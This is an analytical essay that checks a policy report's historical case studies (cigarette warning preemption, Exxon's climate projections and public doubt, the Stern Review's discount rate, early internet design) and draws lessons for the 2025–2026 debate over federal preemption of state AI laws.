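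The House wanted to bar the FTC permanently from requiring warnings in advertisements. In May 1965 the FTC's chairman, Paul Rand Dixon, wrote to Senator Warren Magnuson that such warnings would inform the public better than labels alone. But according to the University of Delaware Library's *cigarette labeling*, Dixon supported a three-year moratorium on FTC action while more information came in about the health effects of smoking. The Surgeon General's committee had reported on those effects sixteen months earlier. Dixon presumably accepted the delay because the alternative was a permanent ban on FTC action, but the call for more evidence still postponed a rule that the existing evidence already justified.

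Bommasani and colleagues write that "regulators failed to provide consumers with broader evidence" by requiring only a one-line warning. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had proposed a much stronger warning, but Congress overruled it. This matters for designing AI rules because the FTC already had enough information and expertise in 1965, so giving it more of either would not have fixed the problem.

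### Earlier rules, and the bill in South Dakota

The label, which took effect in January 1966, was the first federally required health warning on cigarette packs. The working group also calls it "the first regulation of the tobacco industry", but states had regulated cigarettes for some seventy years by then. In 1895 North Dakota passed *An Act to Prohibit the Manufacture, Sale or Use of Adulterated Cigarettes*, which set a fine of up to $50 or up to thirty days in jail for anyone who made, sold or used a cigarette containing a harmful foreign substance. It also banned sales to people under seventeen. Several states went further and banned cigarette sales altogether, as described in *Inherently Bad, and Bad Only* (2024), a history of these laws. Legislatures had repealed almost all of this by 1930, according to *the pernicious weed* (2024), though the bans on selling to minors survived.

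The federal government had also acted. The CDC, the national public health agency, counts seven formal proceedings that the FTC completed between 1945 and 1960 to stop cigarette companies from making medical or health claims. One had begun with a complaint about claims that Kool cigarettes gave extra protection against colds or cured them. The 1965 Act therefore restricted state legislatures and the FTC after both had been regulating cigarettes for decades.

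The working group's example of a stronger state rule is a South Dakota bill that would have put a skull and crossbones on cigarette packs. Citing Susan Wagner's 1971 book *Cigarette Country*, it says that the companies pushed back against the bill. A post by the University of North Carolina's library dates the bill to 1959, six years before the federal law. The working group gives no date, so a reader would naturally assume that the federal law stopped the bill. The label would also have said "Not recommended by state of South Dakota". Luther Hodges, governor of North Carolina, a major tobacco-growing state, sent a telegram of protest to South Dakota's governor, Ralph Herseth. He asked how Herseth would like it if North Carolina made South Dakota's farm products carry a warning about the poisonous selenium in South Dakota's soil. South Dakota killed the bill within three days.

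Cigarette companies may well have lobbied against the bill too, but preemption had nothing to do with its defeat, since the federal Act was still six years away. The episode supports the case for national rules at least as well as the case against them. One state's label threatened another state's farmers, and their governor threatened to retaliate. Similar open fights among fifty legislatures would have hurt trade and might not have produced many good labels. A later Supreme Court ruling is better evidence that the Act blocked real state efforts. The Court concluded that Congress had wanted to prevent many different regulations that were pending at the time.

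### What the states could still do

Congress said it passed the 1965 Act to inform the public that smoking might be hazardous and to protect commerce from "diverse, non-uniform, and confusing" rules on labels and advertising. The Act's preemption clause barred anyone from requiring packs to carry any statement about smoking and health other than the Act's own warning, or requiring advertisements to carry any statement about smoking and health at all. The restriction on the FTC's power over advertising expired in mid-1969.

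As that date approached, the FTC proposed a warning for advertisements, and Congress stepped in again. The Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Cigarette Labeling and Advertising Act and Preemption Revisited* (2009) compares the old and new wording. The 1965 Act had ruled out any required "statement" in advertising, while the 1969 Act ruled out any "requirement or prohibition based on smoking and health" that state law might impose on advertising or promotion. A state ban on cigarette billboards near schools would have fallen outside the old wording because it required no statement, but it was a prohibition under the new wording.

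In exchange, the public got a stronger warning label, which said the Surgeon General had determined that smoking was dangerous. The FTC had wanted the word "dangerous" on packs five years earlier. Congress also banned cigarette advertising on television and radio starting in January 1971. Brandt, the historian who testified for the government, told Friedman of History.com that getting Congress to preempt the agencies became the tobacco industry's overall strategy.

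The exact scope of the clause was unclear until people sued. Rose Cipollone began smoking in 1942. She and her husband sued three cigarette companies in New Jersey in 1983, and she died of lung cancer the next year. The companies argued that the federal Acts protected them from liability for their conduct after 1965. After a four-month trial, the jury found that Liggett, the only big company that had not attended the Plaza Hotel meeting, had, before 1966, failed to warn her and broken assurances made in its advertising. But the jurors also found that she had knowingly taken the risk and was 80% responsible for her illness. They awarded nothing to her estate and $400,000 to her husband, and they rejected the claims of fraud and conspiracy.

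The U.S. Supreme Court decided the case as *Cipollone v. Liggett Group, Inc.* in 1992. Seven of the nine justices held that the 1965 Act barred legislatures and agencies from ordering new warnings but did not bar lawsuits for damages. The justices split over the 1969 Act. Three would have allowed all of the Cipollones' claims and two would have barred all of them, so the middle position of the other four decided the outcome. These four reasoned that a court that makes a company pay damages is regulating its conduct, much as a legislature does, and that the 1969 Act's phrase "requirement or prohibition" therefore covered some lawsuits. They said judges should determine which ones by asking what legal duty the company had allegedly broken.

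Smokers could not sue a company for failing to say more about health in its advertisements after 1969, or for cancelling out the official warning with cheerful advertising. They could still sue over deliberate lies, because the duty not to deceive is a general one that isn't specific to smoking. They could also sue over a broken promise, a conspiracy to hide facts, negligent testing or research, or a failure to disclose facts that state law required the company to report by some route other than advertising, such as to a government agency.

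The cigarette companies had resisted the idea of a warning, but they later used the label as a defence in court. The label gave smokers very little information, yet it made it harder for them to argue that the companies should have told them more.

The Supreme Court ruled on the clause twice more. In *Lorillard v. Reilly* (2001), it struck down Massachusetts rules against outdoor cigarette advertising within 1,000 feet of a school or playground. In *Altria v. Good*, decided in December 2008, smokers of Marlboro Lights accused Philip Morris of deceiving them about how harmful "light" cigarettes were. The low tar figures came from a machine that smoked every cigarette in the same way, but people who switch to light cigarettes often smoke them differently and take in as much tar as before. The smokers sought refunds rather than damages for illness. The Court let them sue under Maine's law on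 unfair trade, by five votes to four, because they were also relying on the duty not to deceive. Courts were still working out what the 1965 Act and its successor allowed 43 years after the first Act passed.

The states kept more power than the working group's summary suggests. They could tax cigarettes, as South Dakota had done since 1923, and they could forbid sales to minors and smoking in public places. In 2009 Congress loosened the preemption clause by letting states restrict the time, place and manner of cigarette advertising, though not its content. Preemption did so much harm because the federal government did little in the areas it had closed to the states. Bailey lists the main consumer safety laws of the next decade, covering packaging, hazardous substances and general product safety, and nearly all of them exempted tobacco. Congress had promised a "comprehensive Federal program",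 but for several years it consisted largely of a one-line warning in small print on cigarette packs.

### Whether a stronger warning would have mattered

Bommasani and colleagues write, without citing a source, that the weak label "inhibited" larger changes in smoking that stronger warnings could have achieved. They cite two relevant works in the same passage, but only for background facts: a 2016 review by Seth Noar and others for the label's wording, and a 1981 article by the economists Lynne Schneider, Benjamin Klein and Kevin Murphy for the date of the Surgeon General's report.

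The label that Congress chose seems to have had almost no effect. The FTC, which had to report to Congress on the label's effects, found "virtually no evidence" that it had made a significant difference, and sales held steady. The FTC's own version might not have worked better. According to polls that Bailey cites, 81% of American adults already agreed in 1964 that smoking was harmful, so most smokers would have learned little from a statement that it might be. A warning of death from cancer would have told them more, because only half of Americans had believed in 1960 that smoking caused lung cancer.

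Television provided a much better test. In 1966 the campaigner John Banzhaf complained to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting, that stations were airing only one side of a controversy. The FCC agreed, and from June 1967 it required stations to air about one free anti-smoking message for every three cigarette advertisements. The airtime was worth an estimated $75 million. Between 1967 and 1970, annual cigarette consumption per person fell about 7%, from 4,280 to 3,985, and the share of adults who smoked fell from 40.7% to 37%. By 1969, 70% of Americans believed that smoking caused lung cancer.

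Bailey credits the messages with the decline. Other things were changing too, so the messages probably did not cause the full 7%, but the industry behaved as if they worked. It had been spending $200 million a year on television and radio advertising, and Bailey explains that it agreed to stop because it realised the free messages would then end as well.

Later evidence on pack warnings is moderately encouraging. Noar's review covers studies that followed smokers as governments strengthened warnings, often by replacing text with pictures. On the whole, it links stronger warnings to better knowledge of the risks and less smoking. But governments often raise tobacco taxes or restrict smoking in public at around the same time, so before-and-after studies tend to overstate the effect of the warnings alone. The United States has been a poor place to study such effects. Congress required four warnings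 that were more explicit in 1984 and ordered graphic ones in 2009, but the companies fought the graphic warnings in court for more than a decade.

The working group is therefore probably right that a stronger warning would have reduced smoking, but the label on its own looks like a small part of what the country lost. It lost more when the 1965 Act suspended the FTC's power over cigarette advertising, because repeated, prominent messages had a visible effect once a different agency required them.

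### The dispute over state AI laws

Some public comments on the working group's draft worried that California's rules would clash with those of other states, and the final version said more about state and federal roles. A proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws made the question urgent. The House passed it, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July 2025 to remove it from President Trump's spending bill. The moratorium was harsher than the cigarette law in one respect, because it would have blocked state AI rules without replacing them with even a weak federal rule.

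In December 2025 Trump tried to bypass Congress with an executive order. It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify the ones it considered too burdensome. An executive order cannot override a state law by itself. The Congressional Research Service explains that courts presume federal law leaves the states' powers intact unless Congress clearly intended otherwise. Congress had passed no law on frontier models that showed such an intent.

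Supporters of a national rule then began to offer more in return. On 4 June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft House bill. It would have made large developers address and disclose "catastrophic" risks and barred states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind would have faced audits twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. One safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

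By September, Senate negotiators were working on a stronger version. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, cited a Reuters report that their draft would place a duty of care on AI companies, legally requiring them to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. It would also let the federal government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws. Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, counted dozens of other AI bills before the two chambers at the time. The Senate draft paired preemption with a federal power that no state had, whereas just over a year earlier preemption had been proposed with nothing in return.

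The argument for one national rule is stronger for AI than it was for cigarettes. A cigarette company can print a different pack for each state, at some cost. A developer trains one model and offers it everywhere, so a state that regulates how companies train models regulates them for the whole country. California would in effect be making rules for Texans, who cannot vote there. State legislators also introduced hundreds of AI bills in 2024 alone, according to Bommasani and colleagues, and a big developer can afford lawyers to track them much more easily than a start-up can.

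These points apply less strongly to the laws the working group favours. If several states require a company to publish its safety practices, it can usually write one document that satisfies them all, provided the states coordinate their definitions. The group asks them to do so, and says states should leave room for federal action that gives consumers "a comparable degree of protection". The 1965 Act would not have met that condition, because it protected smokers much less than the FTC's rule would have. The ten-year moratorium would not have met it either. The Senate draft might well meet it, depending on whether the government would use its power to block a model.

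Congress could also set a minimum and let states go beyond it. This would not satisfy companies that want a single set of rules, but it would protect the public if the federal standard proved too weak. The cigarette law instead made one mild warning both the minimum and the maximum.

The House draft's three-year limit offers some protection against that mistake, but the history of the cigarette law suggests it may offer less than it seems to. Congress put an expiry date on the restriction on advertising in 1965, and when that date came, it passed a broader clause with no expiry date for the states. The deadline did at least force Congress to reconsider, which led to the broadcast ban. For AI companies and states, the more immediate difficulty would be interpreting the phrase "targeting the development of AI models". California's SB 53, which requires developers to disclose safety information,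 probably fits that description, but a lawsuit over a chatbot's advice to a teenager might not. The Supreme Court first interpreted the cigarette clause 27 years after Congress wrote it, so a three-year ban could easily expire before the courts settled what it covered.

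## Oil companies: climate projections in private and doubt in public

American cities, counties and states have sued oil companies, accusing them of misleading the public about climate change, and these lawsuits also raise the question of whether federal law blocks claims under state law. The working group uses the same companies to argue for third-party assessment. Bommasani and colleagues write that energy companies ran sophisticated climate models from the 1960s through the 1980s, predicted global warming accurately and held "conclusive" evidence of it, but told the public that the science was uncertain. The companies' own papers support the claim about what they told the public. The rest of the account needs correcting, and the corrections make it less clear what an outside assessor would have added.

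### The 1968 report to the American Petroleum Institute

In 1968 Elmer Robinson and R. C. Robbins of the Stanford Research Institute reviewed the science of gaseous air pollutants for the American Petroleum Institute (API), the largest oil industry trade association in the United States. Much of their review concerned gases such as sulphur dioxide and carbon monoxide, but they also discussed carbon dioxide, warning that "significant temperature changes are almost certain to occur by the year 2000" and listing melting ice caps and rising seas among the possible results.

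Bommasani and colleagues cite this as an example of the "groundbreaking research" that energy companies had conducted by the late 1960s. But Robinson and Robbins were summarising what university and government scientists had already published, much as Claude Teague did for R. J. Reynolds in 1953. The review gave the industry's leaders no information that outsiders lacked, but after paying for it they could not claim ignorance of the research.

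Robinson and Robbins also thought it realistic that carbon dioxide would rise 25% by 2000. The working group repeats this figure without giving a baseline, and the forecast's accuracy depends on it. The observatory at Mauna Loa in Hawaii measured about 323 parts per million in 1968 and just under 370 in 2000, a rise of 14%. The rise was 32% from the pre-industrial level, which scientists now put at about 280. Scientists in the 1960s put the nineteenth-century level higher, at roughly 290 to 295, which makes the rise between 25% and 28%.

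President Johnson's Science Advisory Committee had published the same 25% figure in 1965, and its main text described it as an increase over the carbon dioxide level at the time. If Robinson and Robbins meant it in that sense, they forecast nearly twice the rise that occurred. According to the historian Benjamin Franta, they did much better in a supplement the year after their report, which put the level in 2000 at 370 parts per million. Such a forecast depends on how much fuel people burn and how much of the gas stays in the air, so it can be wrong even when the climate science behind it is sound.

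### Exxon's own research

Exxon began serious work on the subject about a decade later. In July 1977 James Black, a company scientist, briefed its management committee on the greenhouse effect. One of his graphs, from the climate scientist J. Murray Mitchell, showed carbon dioxide pushing the Earth into a "super-interglacial", hotter than at any time in at least 150,000 years. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) compares this graph with modern simulations. In a written version of the briefing the next year, Black reported that humanity had "a time window of five to ten years" before hard decisions about energy might become critical.

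In 1979 Exxon fitted instruments to a supertanker, the *Esso Atlantic*, to measure carbon dioxide in the air and sea along its route and learn how quickly the oceans absorb the gas. It dropped the project in the early 1980s and concentrated on computer models, mostly in collaboration with academics. Its corporate planning department produced one forecast entirely in-house in 1981. Exxon included that forecast in a briefing, marked as proprietary, that it circulated widely among managers in 1982.

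In September 1982 Roger Cohen, who directed a theoretical research laboratory at Exxon, wrote that "a clear scientific consensus has emerged" about the warming to expect from carbon dioxide, and that Exxon's results agreed with it. He argued that the company had an ethical responsibility to let its scientists publish. Exxon allowed them to, whereas Reynolds had kept Alan Rodgman's work on cigarette smoke private. In 1985 Brian Flannery of Exxon and Martin Hoffert, a physicist at New York University, published their projections in a US Department of Energy volume, where government officials could read them.

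### The briefing, the booklet and the advertisements

In February 1980, John Laurmann, an engineer at Stanford University, briefed the American Petroleum Institute's task force on carbon dioxide and climate, which included staff from several oil companies. According to the minutes, he expected warming of 1°C around 2005 to be barely noticeable, warming of 2.5°C around 2038 to have major economic consequences, and warming of 5°C around 2067 to be catastrophic worldwide. He also said that replacing an energy source takes decades, so there was no time to spare.

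Bommasani and colleagues quote Laurmann's warning that climate change could "bring world economic growth to a halt". They leave out the date, which was about 2025 according to the minutes, assuming growth in carbon dioxide of 3% a year. By then the world had warmed by roughly 1.4°C, and its economy was still growing. Laurmann had stressed that his estimates might be far off, so the error doesn't count much against him, but it does show that the task force heard solid physics alongside very rough economics.

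Six months after the briefing, the API published *Two Energy Futures: A National Choice for the 80s*, a booklet that promoted a large expansion of fossil fuels and played down the risk to the climate. Bommasani and colleagues say the booklet misrepresented the views of prominent scientists and contradicted the astronomer Carl Sagan's research, which warned of profound consequences from changes in global temperature.

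The larger campaign came in the late 1980s, when governments began to discuss limits on emissions. A 1988 Exxon memo proposed that the company "emphasize the uncertainty in scientific conclusions" about the greenhouse effect. From 1989 Exxon and the API belonged to the Global Climate Coalition, a lobbying group of oil, coal, car and other companies. In 1995 the coalition's own technical advisers wrote in a draft primer for members that the scientific basis of the greenhouse effect "is well established and cannot be denied", and that the arguments of contrarian scientists were unconvincing. The coalition continued to publicize those arguments.

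Mobil bought space in the *New York Times* for years to comment on public affairs, and ExxonMobil continued the practice after the two companies merged in 1999. In a 2017 study, Supran and Oreskes compared these advertisements with the companies' internal documents and scientific papers. About 80% of the internal documents and 83% of the papers acknowledged that climate change was real and caused by humans. Only 12% of the advertisements did, while 81% expressed doubt.

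Senior executives said similar things in their own names. Lee Raymond, ExxonMobil's chief executive, said in 1999 that projections rested on "completely unproven climate models, or, more often, sheer speculation". In 2005 he told a television interviewer that science could not yet determine whether humans were causing the warming. His successor, Rex Tillerson, said in 2015 that nobody really knew how the climate at 600 parts per million of carbon dioxide would differ from that at 450, because "the models simply are not that good". Supran and colleagues point out that Exxon's 1982 forecast implies a difference of 1.3°C between those levels.

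### How accurate the projections were

To measure how good Exxon's knowledge had been, Supran and colleagues reviewed 32 internal documents and 72 scientific papers. They found 12 that forecast both global temperature and the carbon dioxide or other influences driving it. Seven were internal memos from 1977 to 1985, and five were peer-reviewed publications from 1985 to 2003. Some gave separate forecasts for high and low emissions, which made 16 projections in all. Company scientists produced 12 of the projections with models they had built or run, and took the other four from outside sources.

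All the models were fairly simple energy balance models, which compare the sunlight coming in to the planet with the heat going out. Extra carbon dioxide slows the escape of heat. The size of this effect, called the radiative forcing, is about 5.35 watts per square metre times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the new concentration to the old. Doubling the concentration therefore adds about 3.7 watts per square metre. The Earth warms until outgoing heat again matches incoming sunlight, and the oceans delay the warming by absorbing much of the heat.

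The researchers compared each projection with measured temperatures from its publication up to 2019, or to its final year if that came sooner. They first compared the forecast and observed warming per decade. But a modeller who understood the climate perfectly would fail this test if they guessed wrongly how much coal and oil people would burn. So the researchers also compared the warming per unit of forcing, scaled up to a doubling of carbon dioxide. For example, if temperature rises 0.5°C while forcing rises 1 watt per square metre, a doubling would raise temperature by about 1.85°C.

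A projection counted as consistent with observations if the difference between the two could plausibly be zero, given the uncertainty in both. (Formally, the 95% confidence interval of the difference had to include zero.) Supran and colleagues counted the successes both by individual projection and by the graph or table in which the projections appeared:

| | Consistent on warming over time | Consistent on warming per unit of forcing |
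|---|---|---|
| 16 projections | 10 (63%) | 12 (75%) |
| 12 graphs and tables | 10 (83%) | 9 (75%) |

Bommasani and colleagues misread the figure they took from these results when they write that Exxon's researchers modelled warming "with 63%-83% accuracy". The range is the share of forecasts that passed, not a measure of how close each forecast came to the truth, and its width comes mostly from the choice of what to count.

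A different measure, the skill score, shows how close the forecasts came. It is one minus the ratio of the forecast's error to the error of predicting no warming. If the world warms by 0.20°C per decade and a model predicted 0.15°C, the model's error is 0.05°C and the error of predicting no warming is 0.20°C, so the score is 1 − 0.05/0.20, or 75%. A forecast of 0.25°C also scores 75%. A forecast of 0.45°C scores minus 25%, because predicting no warming would have been closer.

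The 16 projections had an average skill of 67% on both tests. Those from Exxon's own models averaged 72% on warming over time and 75% on warming per unit of forcing. The best, from Hoffert and Flannery's 1985 publication, scored 99% on warming over time. The 1977 projection scored 22% on one test and minus 49% on the other because it predicted too much warming. The planning department's forecast from the 1982 briefing scored 82% on warming over time but narrowly failed the consistency test. It had no error bars, so a small miss counted as a failure, whereas a forecast with wide error bars could have passed.

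Of the 16 projections, 12 were the company's own, and these came from only three models. Seven came from the model that Flannery and Hoffert used in 1985, four from a later model, and one from the planning department's forecast. Small changes to one model could therefore have shifted the percentages a lot. Two of the researchers, Supran and Oreskes, have given expert input to lawsuits against oil companies and supported campaigns to sell shares in them. They disclose this in the paper, and the researchers took their method from an earlier evaluation of academic models by Zeke Hausfather and others, so they did not design the test to suit their conclusion.

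That evaluation covered 18 academic and government projections, whose average skill was 69%. Their average projected warming was 0.19°C per decade, compared with 0.20°C for the projections in Exxon's documents. Supran and colleagues conclude that the company knew as much as academic and government scientists. The comparison does not support the stronger claim by Bommasani and colleagues that companies had "unique insights into climate impacts".

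### How strong the evidence was

By 1982 Exxon's scientists had strong reasons to expect that burning fossil fuels would warm the planet. The uncertainty in their projections averaged about 21% either way, close to the 16% that independent academics reported, and the projected ranges never included zero warming. An executive who later told the public that scientists could not tell whether fossil fuels warmed the climate was contradicting Exxon's own scientists.

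"Conclusive" is still too strong a word for the evidence as a whole. In 1979 a National Academy of Sciences committee chaired by the meteorologist Jule Charney estimated that doubling carbon dioxide would eventually warm the Earth by 1.5 to 4.5°C. The top of this range is three times the bottom, which makes a big difference to anyone deciding how fast to replace oil and coal. Nobody had yet clearly detected the human effect in temperature records either. In ten internal reports and one publication between 1979 and 1985, Exxon's scientists estimated when the effect would stand out from natural variation, and the middle estimate was 2000, give or take five years. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses the science, announced in 1995 that it could discern a human influence. Forecasts of the damage to farms, coasts and economies, including Laurmann's,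 were weaker still.

The working group argues for acting before the evidence is conclusive, so it does not need the stronger word. Climate change in 1980 is a much better example of when to do so than the group's own summary suggests. The direction of the change was clear but its size was uncertain, and the temperature record would take another 15 or 20 years to settle the matter.

The case also supports the working group's claim that simulations can give useful warning of a harm that nobody has observed. A senator in 1982 could not have used the skill scores, which date from 2023, but would have had other good reasons to trust the models. Physicists had understood since the nineteenth century how carbon dioxide absorbs heat, and separate groups had built models that roughly agreed. AI safety tests lack comparable support from established science and from agreement between separate models.

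### What outside assessors could have added

Governments had plenty of independent climate assessments. The 1965 report to President Johnson came from outside the oil industry, and its panel on carbon dioxide included Roger Revelle and Charles David Keeling, two leading researchers in the field. Frank Ikard, the API's president, described the report's warning to API members within days of its release, so information was passing from the government to the industry. The foreword to the Charney committee's report warned that "a wait-and-see policy may mean waiting until it is too late". The Department of Energy funded climate research throughout the years when Exxon was doing its own.

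Outside experts who accepted the science did not always recommend action either. In 1983 another National Academy committee, led by the physicist William Nierenberg, expected substantial warming but advised more research before any major change in energy policy. The committee included well-known economists who thought people could adapt and that abandoning fossil fuels early might cost too much. An assessor auditing Exxon's models that year could have told Congress only that the models matched the mainstream view Congress already had.

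A defender of the working group's argument can reply that independent reports lost much of their influence because companies worked so hard to dispute them. This is plausible for the 1990s. Before then there was little organised opposition, because few governments were proposing to limit emissions. In 1998 a group that included API and Exxon staff drafted a plan for influencing public opinion before the Senate took up the Kyoto Protocol, the treaty that set emission limits for rich countries. They defined victory partly as getting average citizens to recognise "uncertainties in climate science". In notes for a meeting three years later, State Department officials planned to tell members of the Global Climate Coalition that President Bush had rejected the treaty "in part based on input from you".

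That is strong evidence that the industry influenced American policy, but it doesn't isolate the effect of doubt about the science, because the coalition also lobbied on cost. In 1997, before diplomats had finished negotiating the treaty, the Senate voted 95 to 0 against any agreement that would seriously harm the US economy or set limits for rich countries alone. Even senators who fully accepted the science could support that resolution. Countries whose politicians argued less about the science did adopt climate policies sooner, such as Sweden, which introduced a carbon tax in 1991. Even so, world emissions from fossil fuels have risen by more than half since 1990, because cutting them is expensive and each country gains if others do it first.

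The doubt that oil companies expressed in public probably delayed action in the United States by some years, especially between the late 1980s and the 2000s. This supports rules against deceptive statements more than it supports outside testing. Third-party assessment would have been more useful for examining the companies' own plans, which they did know better than anyone else. Supran and colleagues found five Exxon and ExxonMobil studies, published between 1982 and 2005, that estimated how much carbon the world could still emit while limiting warming. These estimates agreed reasonably well with current ones. As far as Supran and colleagues know, the company did not warn investors that such a limit might leave some of its oil and gas unsaleable. An auditor with access to its investment plans could have asked whether they allowed for that.

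### ExxonMobil's defence and the lawsuits

ExxonMobil denies that it hid what it knew. It points out that its scientists published their research and took part in the IPCC's work, and it accuses its critics of picking alarming sentences out of documents that also discussed uncertainty. It has also objected to comparing advertisements with internal papers, because Mobil, then a separate company, placed the earlier advertisements, while Exxon did most of the early research.

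The publications answer the charge of secrecy well, but they do little to rebut the charge of deception, because a company has less excuse for calling forecasts speculation when its own scientists have published accurate ones. The merger complicates comparisons for the 1990s, but Raymond and Tillerson were running the merged company when they made their statements in 1999, 2005 and 2015.

The company also cites a victory in court. New York's attorney general had accused ExxonMobil of misleading investors about how it allowed for future climate rules, by telling them it assumed one cost for carbon emissions while using lower figures to plan projects. Justice Barry Ostrager heard the case without a jury and ruled for the company in December 2019. He found that the state had not proved that ExxonMobil made any material misstatement that would have misled a reasonable investor. He also wrote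 that "this is a securities fraud case, not a climate change case", and that he did not mean to absolve the company of responsibility for contributing to climate change. The ruling doesn't settle whether the company deceived the public about the science.

No court has settled that yet. State and local governments have been suing oil companies over climate damage and deception for nine years, but Climate Solutions News' *Supreme Court to Open Term With Climate Liability Case* (2026) reported in September that none of the suits had reached trial. The companies have spent much of that time arguing over which courts should hear the cases and which laws apply.

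The oil companies' main argument is now before the Supreme Court in a case from Boulder, Colorado, where the city and county want them to pay towards the cost of heat waves, wildfires, droughts and floods. According to Ballotpedia's *Suncor Energy Inc. v. County Commissioners of Boulder County*, the justices must decide whether federal law rules out state-law claims for injuries from interstate and international emissions, and whether they have jurisdiction to hear the case. *Supreme Court Weighs Landmark Climate Deception Case Against Oil Companies* (Kusnetz, 2026) reports that the ruling could determine whether more than two dozen similar suits proceed.

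Eight justices heard the case on 5 October 2026, after Samuel Alito withdrew. They seemed divided, according to Ford's *The Supreme Court Splinters in an Important Climate Case* (2026). Law360's *Justices Unsure Climate Lawsuits Are A Constitutional Matter* reported that they were reluctant to hold that the Constitution forbids such suits but doubted whether the suits could succeed. The Court had not ruled by early December. A tie would leave the Colorado decision in place and set no precedent for other states.

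Other judges have not waited. On 2 November Judge Adele Ridenour let Multnomah County, which includes most of Portland, Oregon, proceed with a suit for more than $51 billion. The county says the companies' deception left it unprepared for a 2021 heat wave that killed 69 residents. The companies argued that federal law on air pollution blocked the claims. In a passage quoted by Multnomah County (2026), Ridenour replied that emissions were part of how the harm came about, but that the central wrong was the companies' alleged misrepresentation and failure to warn. The Supreme Court made a similar distinction in a 1992 cigarette case.

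This approach helps the county avoid dismissal, but it makes damages harder to win. The county will have to prove that the deception changed what people did and that this change made the harm worse. The working group's policy argument depends on much the same claim, so a trial might produce better evidence for or against it than is now available.

Like the tobacco cases, the climate suits are making internal documents public. *New Documents Add to Evidence in Climate Deception Case Against ExxonMobil* (Kusnetz, 2026) reported in October that filings by the Massachusetts attorney general included previously undisclosed papers on ExxonMobil's internal deliberations. These disclosures could stop if the Supreme Court sides with the companies, or if Congress passes one of the bills that Republicans introduced in September to shield them from climate suits. The Federal Trade Commission, which tried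 to strengthen the cigarette warning in the 1960s, has sided with the companies in the District of Columbia's suit. It told the court that the case rested on a "grab bag" of theories, according to *FTC attacks D.C.'s 'grab bag' climate change lawsuit* (Fisher, 2026).

### The Stern Review and the price of waiting

Bommasani and colleagues end the energy case with an estimate of what delay can cost. A 2006 review for the British government, led by the economist Nicholas Stern, concluded that unchecked climate change would cost at least 5% of world GDP each year, and up to 20% with wider risks and effects included. It estimated that reducing emissions enough to avoid the worst effects would cost about 1% of GDP a year. Bommasani and colleagues take this as proof that projections can guide sensible action even under uncertainty.

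The two figures measure different things, so the comparison is less overwhelming than it looks. The 1% is roughly what the world would have to spend each year by the middle of this century. The 5% is an average over a very long period. Most of the damage in Stern's model falls after 2100, and he converted it into an equally bad steady loss that starts immediately and lasts forever. That conversion depends heavily on the discount rate, the yearly percentage by which economists mark down future costs to compare them with present ones. Spending the 1% would also not prevent all the damage, since the planet would still warm.

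Economists often build this rate from three numbers:

discount rate = *δ* + *η* × *g*

Here *g* is the growth rate of consumption per person. *η* (eta) measures how much less an extra dollar matters to someone richer, so a higher value gives less weight to descendants who will probably be better off. *δ* (delta) is the discount on future people's welfare simply because they live later. Stern thought discounting for this reason was unethical, except to allow for the small chance that humanity dies out first. He set *δ* at 0.1%, *η* at 1 and *g* at 1.3%, which gives a discount rate of 1.4% a year. William Nordhaus, a Yale economist who later won a Nobel prize for his work on climate, preferred values that match the returns people demand on their investments. With *δ* at 1.5%, *η* at 2 and *g* at 2%, the rate is 5.5%.

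At Stern's discount rate of 1.4%, $100 of damage a century from now has a present value of 100 ÷ 1.014¹⁰⁰, or about $25. At 5.5%, it is 100 ÷ 1.055¹⁰⁰, or about 47 cents. Someone who uses Stern's rate should therefore be willing to pay more than fifty times as much today to prevent the same damage as someone who uses 5.5%, even if they agree completely about the climate science.

Nordhaus still favoured a carbon tax, but one that would start low and rise over time, while Stern wanted deep cuts soon. Other critics accepted Stern's conclusion but disagreed with his reasoning. Martin Weitzman of Harvard argued that uncertainty about the right rate favours a low one. If 1.4% and 5.5% are equally likely to be right, the expected present value of the $100 is the average of $25 and 47 cents, or nearly $13. A single rate of about 2.1% gives the same value, and that rate is much closer to Stern's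 than to Nordhaus's. Weitzman also thought that a small chance of catastrophic warming mattered more than the choice of rate. When Moritz Drupp and others later surveyed about 200 economists who had published on discounting, the median recommended rate was 2%.

Stern's numbers therefore don't follow from the climate evidence alone, and the working group should have said so. His case for early action still holds at a discount rate of 2%, though by a smaller margin. The choice of rate matters much less for nearer harms. Damage of $100 in ten years is worth $87 today at 1.4% and about $59 at 5.5%, so Stern and Nordhaus would differ by a factor of only 1.5. Some experts expect the gravest AI risks to arrive within about ten years, and for those risks the dispute is mainly about how likely the harm is.

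## The internet: security weaknesses in early designs and the 1988 Morris worm

The internet's designers published their work openly and had no commercial reason to dispute its weaknesses, so this case involves none of the deception found in the histories of tobacco and oil. Bommasani and colleagues use it to illustrate path dependence, arguing that by the time the internet became a commercial network "the opportunity to secure the foundational infrastructure had passed". That is a fair description of how networks direct traffic to one another, but a poor one of encryption, which engineers later added with great success, and of the 1988 worm, which takes up much of the report's account.

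### What the designers wanted

In 1981 David Clark, a computer scientist at MIT, took charge of the architecture of TCP/IP, the core rules computers use to exchange data on the internet. He explained the reasoning behind them in *The Design Philosophy of the DARPA Internet Protocols* (1988). DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funded the project and wanted an effective way to use its existing networks together, starting with the ARPANET, which linked research computers around the country, and a network that sent data by radio.

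Clark listed seven further goals in order of importance. The first was to keep the network working when parts of it failed, because a military network might have to operate in wartime. The next three were to carry different kinds of traffic, accept different kinds of network and let separate organisations manage their own parts. Low cost and ease of connecting a computer ranked lower, and accounting for who used which resources came last.

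The paper's list of goals did not include security. When Clark reissued the paper with comments in 2013, he found it "somewhat odd" that the word did not appear in it. Security came first in his own list of goals for a future internet, from around 2008.

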